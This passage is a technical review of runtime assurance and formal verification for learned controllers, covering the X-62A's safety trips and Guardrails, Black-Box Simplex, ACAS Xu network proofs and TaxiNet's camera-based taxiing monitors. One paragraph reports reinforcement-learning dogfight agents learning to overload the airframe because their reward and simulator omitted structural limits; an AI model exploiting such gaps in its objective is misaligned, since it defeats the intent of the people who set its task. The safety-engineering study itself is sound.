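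Control must also eventually return to the primary controller, unless the backup is good enough to finish the journey. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the vehicle is back inside the safe set. The car can then brake hard for a moment, release the brakes, speed up and brake hard again. A latched monitor keeps the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition. Auto GCAS holds its pull-up until the jet is clear of the terrain, and other systems wait for a person to reset them.

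A neural variant of Simplex also returns control, and it retrains the network after an intervention, which should make later interventions less frequent. Its backup controller still has to be verified beforehand.

### A backup controller that nobody has verified

For many machines, engineers cannot easily design a backup controller that they can prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need one (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under software control). The primary controller proposes one command, and an unverified backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow it. The decision logic simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence would keep the machine safe indefinitely, the logic stores it and carries out its first command. If the sequence is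 unsafe or arrives too late, the logic discards it and continues with the one it stored earlier.

The proof is by induction. The vehicle starts with a safe stored sequence, and the decision logic replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available, however badly both controllers behave. The proof depends on the first sequence being safe and on the decision logic never accepting an unsafe one.

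Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated groups of F-16s that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup controller used neural networks for collision avoidance that were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three jets and the networks alone, two jets passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the runtime checks and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four jets, both versions were safe, but the networks alone made unnecessary detours that kept the jets at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet with the checks.

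These results depend on fast computation. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the same laptop simulated all 15 jets in the largest test one after another, it would run at less than four times real time. It could then simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. At the networks' strongest turn rate, 3 degrees per second, a jet would turn little more than 20 degrees in those seven seconds. A real aircraft would need faster code or parallel processors, which could probably make the simulation fast enough.

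### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler approach, in which a filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. The function is again a margin h that is zero at the edge of the safe set. At each moment, the filter picks the command u closest to the desired command u_des, subject to a condition on how fast the margin may shrink:

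minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin is allowed to shrink quickly far from the edge, where α(h) is large, but not at all at the edge.

For the car, ignoring the delay and setting α(h) = kh, the condition reduces to a limit on acceleration:

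u ≤ b(kh/v − 1)

If k is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the limit is zero at 53 metres from the obstacle, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 43 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² at 33 metres. If the driver is already braking harder than the limit requires, the filter changes nothing. Smoother intervention has to start earlier. If k were halved, the car would have to stop accelerating 73 metres from the obstacle instead of 53.

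The condition works only if some available command always satisfies it. For example, a margin that assumes a car can brake at 8 m/s² is too small if the car can only brake at 6 m/s². Finding a valid h is the hard part, as it is with a precomputed region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no permitted command.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

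The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to fly under experimental control software. In December 2022 the school and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began flying it with agents trained by reinforcement learning, under the Air Combat Evolution programme. Defense News reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the jet flew two weeks of practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places the 21 flights before the dogfights.

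The agents had learned by flying billions of simulated engagements, and they beat human pilots in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the simulations at first had no rules against overloading the airframe. Tighter turns are an advantage in a dogfight, and a reinforcement-learning agent does not learn to respect a limit that its reward and its simulator both leave out. The developers added the structural limits before the live flights. The runtime monitor was there for training gaps that, unlike this one, nobody had noticed.

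That monitor, a set of "safety trips" on the X-62A, is much older than the agents. It dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

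In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed formation flight with a learned controller in the X-62A or a similar test aircraft. They listed angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, roll rate and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) among the quantities the trips may monitor. Monitoring these gives no direct protection against hitting another aircraft, because they all describe the jet's own motion. For that, they proposed a separate filter for collisions and airspace boundaries, with the safety pilot as the last layer of protection.

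In the dogfights, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so a safety pilot had very little time to respond. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that during the dogfights the pilots never had to use the switch that disengaged the agent.

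This record is encouraging but short. Even if none of the 21 flights needed a takeover, the calculation used earlier for failure-free testing would allow a true takeover rate of about one flight in seven. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the flights hardly count as 21 trials of one system. The Air Force's announcement does not report how often the automatic trips intervened, and the officials declined to say who won the dogfights. The programme showed that a test team could contain learned agents in a carefully prepared aircraft with pilots on board, but it did not establish a failure rate for the agents.

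### Guardrails

The safety trips cut off the primary controller completely. In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a gentler system, called Guardrails, which mixes the primary controller's commands with those of a backup. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. The primary controller was always a human pilot, not an AI, and at many of the test points the pilot tried to break the limits.

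Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state x. Its formula for the remaining margin is

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

Here φ_b(θ, x) is the state the aircraft would reach after θ seconds of the manoeuvre, and T is the length of the simulation. The function h_b is zero or positive in the backup set, so the first term checks that the manoeuvre ends there. The function h measures the margin to the limits, so the second term is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. The safe set contains all states for which h_I is at least zero, and it is called implicit because nobody computes its boundary in advance.

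The system then blends the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I})

λ rises from close to zero far inside the safe set, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has control. The constant β sets how sharply authority shifts. The backup's share is 5 percent when h_I equals 3/β and 37 percent when h_I equals 1/β. Unlike a control barrier filter, this rule needs no derivatives of the margin and no optimisation, so it takes little computation for an aircraft with many state variables.

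The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from a boundary ahead while keeping it clear of the altitude limits. The turn radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so the jet has to start turning at least that far from a boundary straight ahead. Steeper banks make tighter turns but put more load on the aircraft and crew. The load in a level turn is 1/cos φ times the force of gravity, so the 4 g limit in these tests allowed a bank of about 75 degrees. In one test with that limit, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it out of forbidden airspace.

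Guardrails kept the jet within its altitude limits and outside the forbidden airspace in every test. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, although the command stayed within bounds. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their model, which treated the response of the controls as a simple lag when the real response was more complicated.

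The jet also bounced gently up and down near the altitude floor when the pilot kept pushing towards it, because authority moved back and forth between the pilot and the backup as the margin changed. A sharper transfer of authority or a stronger backup manoeuvre would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The guardrails began to act quite far from the floor. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and the system did not limit this loss.

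The mathematics would also apply to a learned agent, because the proof makes only mild assumptions about the primary controller's commands. A determined pilot is a demanding test, but a network can issue rapid commands that no human would, and the oscillations might be different. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation closer to that case, in which a control barrier filter supervised a reinforcement-learned network on a detailed model of the X-62A. The network's only task was to hold steady, level flight.

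### Missile evasion and a live target

Learned agents returned to the X-62A in autumn 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) describes agents that flew the jet to evade simulated missiles in more than 100 test points. The project, called Have Remy, trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied dynamics, in the hope that the real aircraft's dynamics would fall within the range. Aerospace America reports that the team flew at least five agents in about half a dozen flights. The crew took over when an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters.

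One manoeuvre surprised the crew. To go left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The agent instead banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive. The reports do not suggest that this was unsafe, but it shows that a manoeuvre can stay within every physical limit a monitor checks and still be one that nobody expected. Lockheed Martin also tested algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. These might flag such cases, but they would miss an unexpected manoeuvre that had also appeared in simulation.

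Agents in these tests responded to simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an agent steered the X-62A towards a real T-38 jet using data from an onboard infrared sensor. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights. The company calls the system reliable but does not give the number of attempts or describe what protected the T-38. Real sensors make measurement errors, and a collision monitor that used the same sensor to locate the T-38 would be subject to the same errors.

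### What the guarantee depends on

These proofs all show that a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there whatever the primary controller does, provided that several assumptions hold.

The vehicle must behave like its model. If the car from the earlier example is on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², a monitor that acts at 37 metres is too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers can plan for the worst case by calculating every state the vehicle might reach under a range of conditions. But a monitor set for a wet road must start braking at 71 metres even when the road is dry, and that is still too late if the road is icy.

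The measured state must also be accurate. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the same car would hit the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s, even with perfect brakes. Auto GCAS checks its supporting systems because a navigation failure could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. When it detects such a failure, it does not intervene, which prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. Such checks can catch missing or implausible data, but they do not catch a wrong position from a camera network if that position is plausible. A later section describes this problem in a taxiing aircraft.

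One fault can also weaken several layers of protection at once. Hobbs and colleagues list GPS dropouts, lost communications, failed sensors and a pilot losing consciousness from high g-forces among the causes of hazards in their proposed flight. The pilot is the last layer, but a violent manoeuvre by the learned controller could disable him just when he needs to take over. Their plan relies on automatic safety trips to keep the jet within tighter limits, and on flying only in daylight and good visibility so that the pilot can see the other aircraft.

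The monitor has to finish its calculation, and the controls have to respond, before the vehicle leaves the safe set. Stored command sequences protect against a late calculation, but not against actuator delays that the model leaves out.

Finally, a safe manoeuvre has to exist. Guardrails could turn the jet away from one straight boundary, but a second boundary behind it would eventually require another turn. Other moving vehicles make the problem harder, because the safe set then depends on what they might do. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the lead aircraft flies a planned, predictable path, which a dogfight opponent would not do. If designers allow for every manoeuvre the opponent could make, the jet may have very little room left to fight.

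Separate safety rules can also conflict. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a modular design that responds to the most urgent threat first, so a jet might avoid the ground by crossing into forbidden airspace. A single monitor that considers both threats can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### When runtime assurance is the wrong choice

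A monitor and a backup controller add cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. They also need their own testing and certification. In their tutorial, Hobbs and her co-authors therefore advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can meet the requirements, when ordinary testing gives enough confidence, or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. Runtime assurance may also be unnecessary if a failure would not threaten safety or the mission.

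Their first condition helps determine whether a vehicle needs a learned component. It does not if the verified backup controller can do the whole job well enough. Runtime assurance makes most sense where the backup can keep the vehicle safe for a while but cannot perform the vehicle's task. For example, a level turn can keep an aircraft from crossing a boundary, but it cannot win a dogfight. Exhaustive verification of a neural network is a realistic alternative to runtime assurance only if the network is small and engineers can state exactly what it should do.

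## A collision-avoidance network small enough to check by proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that determines when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from another aircraft, the intruder. Researchers have built versions in which neural networks select the turn. These networks are very small and have a precisely defined task, so engineers can try to prove before flight that the networks behave correctly, instead of relying on a monitor to catch errors in flight.

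The original design uses no machine learning. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next situation after each possible action. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, to score every action in every situation. The scores weigh the risk of collision against needless alerts and are stored in a large table. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and chooses the action with the best score.

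The table has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

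This table is too large for the computers that aircraft carry. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores, and report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

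Most later research uses an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and returns five scores. Each has about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

### How a proof about a network works

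Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs between the tested ones. A proof can cover all of them. It starts from a property, which specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet there. A program then searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

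The search is possible because the units in these networks are simple. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit is therefore either on or off, and in both cases its output is a linear function of its input. Once the program assumes a case for every unit, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can determine exactly whether a counterexample exists.

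Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y, similar to an example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use to explain their method:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 2. Two units give four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible values of x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
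| On | Off | 0 to 2 | x | 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The first case contains counterexamples, such as x = 1.8, so the property is false. If the condition were that y never exceeds 2, no case would contain a counterexample, and four small calculations would prove the property for every x in the range.

With 300 units, an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to try. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, avoids most of them by temporarily letting a unit's output be inconsistent with its input. In the example, it would start with every value at zero and look for an output of at least 1.5. It would set y to 1.5, which requires an output of 1.5 from the first unit. That unit's input would still be zero, so the program would raise it to 1.5 and then raise x to match. All the equations would then hold,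 and the program would have found a counterexample, x = 1.5, without splitting the problem into cases.

Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. It also keeps calculating the range of values each unit can take, because a unit whose input can never be negative is always on and needs no splitting. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some networks and properties will probably always take impractically long to check.

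### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the prototype. Three that they proved for one network each are left out here:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
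| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

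The last counterexample was a real error, an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already revealed this error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Engineers can thus write the wrong property even for a system this simple, which would make a proof of that property less useful.

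Rounding errors are a further weakness. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against these errors did not guarantee a correct answer. The problem persists among the 13 verification tools compared in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Many of these tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs a network rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the limit may appear or disappear with the software version. Engineers can allow for this by proving that properties hold with some margin.

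The tools in the competition can now also check some image classifiers. A typical task is to show that small changes to one picture do not change the label the network gives it, which is much less than showing that the network recognises every pedestrian.

### Correct advice that ends in a collision

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and the network advises a left turn one second and a right turn the next. Both pieces of advice satisfy the property that rules out "clear of conflict", but the drone flies almost straight ahead and hits the intruder. To rule out such a collision, engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of both aircraft, which they call closed-loop verification.

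One approach is to include the aircraft's motion in the property being checked. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues calculated regions in which each advisory is safe, then used Reluplex to check whether a network ever gave an advisory outside its region. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed whole encounters, starting when the intruder comes within about 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres).

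The analysis assumes conditions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone keeps its speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. A collision occurs if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which the analysis checks once a second. A system that fails under these conditions is unlikely to be safe in real ones.

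The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. Every situation in a grid cell then gets the same advice, so the program only has to run the network once per cell, without analysing its units. The method would work equally well for any network with few inputs, whatever its size or type.

The program then works backwards from the collisions. For each group of colliding states, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each possible advisory, and keeps only the states in which the network would have given that advisory. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain, which rules out that group of collisions, or until it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range. In that case it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran replayed such paths without the rounding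 to check whether the original networks also caused the collision. When a path was safe, they refined the grid and tried again.

A coarse grid gave 1,267,200 groups of colliding states to check. The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. In many cases, a fast intruder caught a slow drone that had begun to turn too late. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into the path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

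Random simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. Each batch averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the vertical gap closed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million encounters.

They proved safety when they limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, a calculation that took 32 minutes on a large server. Even the lower speed is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so this proof covers few real drones. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision. They also proved safety, in about a minute, for a drone flying at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185. Both proofs apply only to the version that rounds its inputs, but engineers could choose to fly that version.

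The result is for an early research prototype, and Bak and Tran did not analyse the table that the networks imitate. Some of the collisions may therefore come from the table or the system's limited range rather than from training. The cause would make no difference to the safety of a drone that relied on these networks, but it matters when deciding whether learning is to blame.

### What closed-loop proofs can handle in 2026

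Other tools work forwards from a set of possible states. They calculate an enclosure that contains every state the vehicle could reach one time step later, then repeat the calculation from that enclosure. The enclosure is usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow at every step. If the enclosure contains a forbidden state, the tool cannot determine whether the vehicle could reach that state.

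Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this excess by dividing the problem into smaller pieces wherever the enclosure is too loose. They tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems. It proved the required property in six of the eight problems where the property holds, and calculated the reachable states in the four where it does not. No other tool in the comparison solved a problem that CLIPPER could not. These examples give an idea of the scale:

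| Task | State variables | Units in the network | Time covered | Result with CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 seconds | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Steering a simple car model to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 seconds | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Controlling a rigid body's attitude | 6 | 192 | 3 seconds | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 220 | 2 seconds | Property false; reachable states found in 15 seconds |
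| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 seconds | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 seconds | No answer |

In the cruise control problem, the car ahead brakes abruptly, and the proof shows that the following car keeps a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. An older tool took 111 seconds for the same proof. But the starting conditions are narrow, and the simple car model, for instance, starts within a square 5 centimetres wide. Closed-loop proofs thus work for networks of a few hundred units, vehicle models with up to about a dozen variables, and short manoeuvres, and sometimes fail even then.

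A proof can replace a monitor for the network's output when the network has few inputs, has a precise specification, and is small enough for the available tools. Rounding the inputs relaxes the limit on network size but makes the number of inputs matter more. A grid with 20 values for each of five inputs has 3.2 million cells, which a computer can check quickly, but each added input multiplies the number of cells by 20. A network that processes camera images has thousands of inputs and, as the case of a taxiing aircraft shows, no precise specification.

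Some monitoring would still be necessary, because a proof depends on its assumptions. If the proof covers only some speeds and requires accurate sensors, an onboard monitor has to check the speed and the sensors. Speed is easy to check, but it is hard to check whether the intruder will keep flying straight, so a useful proof would have to allow for an intruder that turns.

### A network with a table as its safety net

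The table can also specify what the networks should do. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid that uses a network where it provably agrees with the table, and the table everywhere else.

Engineers divided the input space into boxes with neighbouring table entries at their corners. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could give only advice that the table gives at one of the corners. If the proof failed, they stored the table entries for that box on board. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. Because the engineers have already listed the situations in which the network might be wrong, this program does not have to recognise trouble as it develops, unlike the monitors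 on the F-15 and F-16.

A fast but approximate tool settled most of the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar program then ran on the rest for another two to three days. According to Christensen and colleagues, the two best versions matched the table about 95 to 96 percent of the time, and the stored parts of the table took up less than 200 kilobytes.

These figures cover 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues considered this pair the worst case in most situations. Many of the collisions Bak and Tran later found involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, which is a reason for caution about that judgment. Covering all the speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slower programs would need eight to ten months, although many computers could share the work.

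Even if the hybrid always agreed with the table, it would be only as safe as the table. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine when advice from ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, is safe under precise assumptions about the aircraft's motion. They found cases where the actual advice conflicted with their theorem. Regulators may still accept agreement with the table as sufficient, because the table is part of an approved standard.

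### Whether the network was needed

Engineers already had the answers in the table and trained a network mainly to save memory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also mentions shorter running times and earlier alerts as possible advantages, and Katz and colleagues note that a network's smooth output can sometimes outperform a table's separate entries. But a designer who values these differences from the table can no longer use agreement with it as proof that the network is right.

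Christensen and colleagues' own figures raise doubts about the memory argument, at least for small systems. They built hybrids for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They ran the networks on every grid point, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that the engineers have checked. The networks were right on 99.65 percent of grid points in the horizontal system and 97.77 percent in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, the two systems take up 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes, respectively.

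A plain table could do the same job in less space. Because the system rounds its inputs and needs only the best advisory, not the scores, the table needs just one byte per grid point. The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, so its table would take about 2 mebibytes. The vertical system has nine networks with about 4 million points each, so its table would take about 35 mebibytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink their vertical hybrid to about 20 mebibytes. But half a byte is enough to encode nine advisories, and using it would shrink the vertical table to less than 18 mebibytes.

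The case for a network is stronger at full size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, so at one byte per point a single part would exceed the flight management computer's 512 megabytes. A full-size hybrid would also be much larger than their prototypes, but they do not estimate its size. Ordinary compression might also work well, because large areas of the table contain the same advice. Damour and colleagues found that 95 percent of the advisories at distances above 10,000 feet were "clear of conflict". Before training a network to replace a trusted table, engineers should therefore compare it with a compressed table and with the cost of adding memory, neither of which would require a proof about a neural network.

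## A taxiing aircraft steered by a camera and a neural network

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a DARPA research programme on the safety of systems with learned components. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has more than two million parameters. Its input is an image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network, and no table gives the right answer for every image.

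The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. For a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule

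φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the cross-track error in metres, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees, with right as positive. An aircraft 8 metres to the right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead therefore steers about 6 degrees to the left.

### Where the network failed

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the line and up to 30 degrees off course, at different times of day and in different weather. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55 percent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9 percent.

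The team then repeated failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the network caused the failures, not the controller.

Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crossed it and interrupted its markings, the aircraft veered off completely. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and performance rose and fell with it. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, these fluctuations disappeared. These are ordinary conditions at airports, unlike the altered photographs that fool image classifiers.

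Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82 or 83 percent. A training set with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway raised it to 86 percent, and only 0.5 percent of runs left the runway, but this network did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. When the team took the network that had reached 82 percent and trained it further with added intersection images, its success rate fell to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 percent failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

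### Why a monitor needs its own measurement

Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres to the right of the centreline and the network estimates 1 metre. The controller then steers less than 1 degree to the left instead of 6. If the paved surface extends 10 metres on each side of the centreline, the aircraft is 2 metres from the edge, but a monitor that uses the network's estimate calculates 9. The safe-set mathematics from the F-16 work would not help, because the monitor would apply it to the wrong position.

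The control loop can also hide the network's error. If the network keeps reporting a position 7 metres too far to the left, the controller steers until the reported distance from the centreline is zero. The aircraft then travels straight, 7 metres from the centreline, but its own records show almost no deviation.

A learned controller with good sensors is easier to supervise than a learned position estimate, because the sensors measure how the aircraft moves after a bad command. When the position estimate is learned, the monitor can detect that movement only if it has another way to measure it.

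That second measurement can be less accurate than the network's because the monitor only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement, while the network has to hold it within 1.5 metres of the centreline. With 10 metres of pavement on each side of the centreline, a monitor that measures position to within 3 metres can intervene at 7 metres and still be in time, if the aircraft stops quickly enough.

### Four monitors for one aircraft

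Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to add runtime assurance to Boeing's taxiing platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors, three of which estimate the cross-track error without the neural network:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
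| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's movement from GPS velocity | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up movement from measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate | When neither GPS nor computer vision is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or halting |

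A selector continually chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. This suits sensors whose errors grow at different rates. A sideways error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity would put the estimated position off by 3 metres after a minute. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration would put the inertial estimate off by only half a metre after 10 seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute. The computer-vision monitor doesn't accumulate errors like this, and the system uses it to reset the GPS estimate.

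The selector depends on each monitor's confidence being realistic, because it can choose a wrong estimate that has high confidence. The vision monitor's confidence is the least reliable, since some of the shadows and missing markings that cause errors in the network probably affect the monitor too. At an intersection, the monitor could detect the wrong line, and a reset could pass that error to the GPS estimate. The inertial monitor could then start from the same wrong position. The GPS and inertial estimates are therefore independent of the camera only between resets.

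GPS may also make the network unnecessary. If GPS were accurate enough to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a conventional controller could use it to steer. The design makes more sense where GPS is too coarse for steering but accurate enough to show that the aircraft is heading off the pavement.

### Continue, slow down or halt

A second component, the contingency manager, uses the selected estimate to choose whether the aircraft should taxi at normal speed, slow down or stop. The choice depends on both the current cross-track error and the error predicted for the point where the aircraft would stop.

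Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline, points 10 degrees outward and can brake at 1 m/s². At 5 m/s, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves 2.2 metres further out, which takes it just past an edge 10 metres from the centreline. At 2.5 m/s, it needs about 3 metres to stop and moves half a metre further out.

Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain, because the camera keeps capturing new views while the aircraft moves. If the aircraft stopped, the images would stay much the same. Slowing first therefore helps to meet one of the project's safety requirements, which was to avoid needless stops on the runway.

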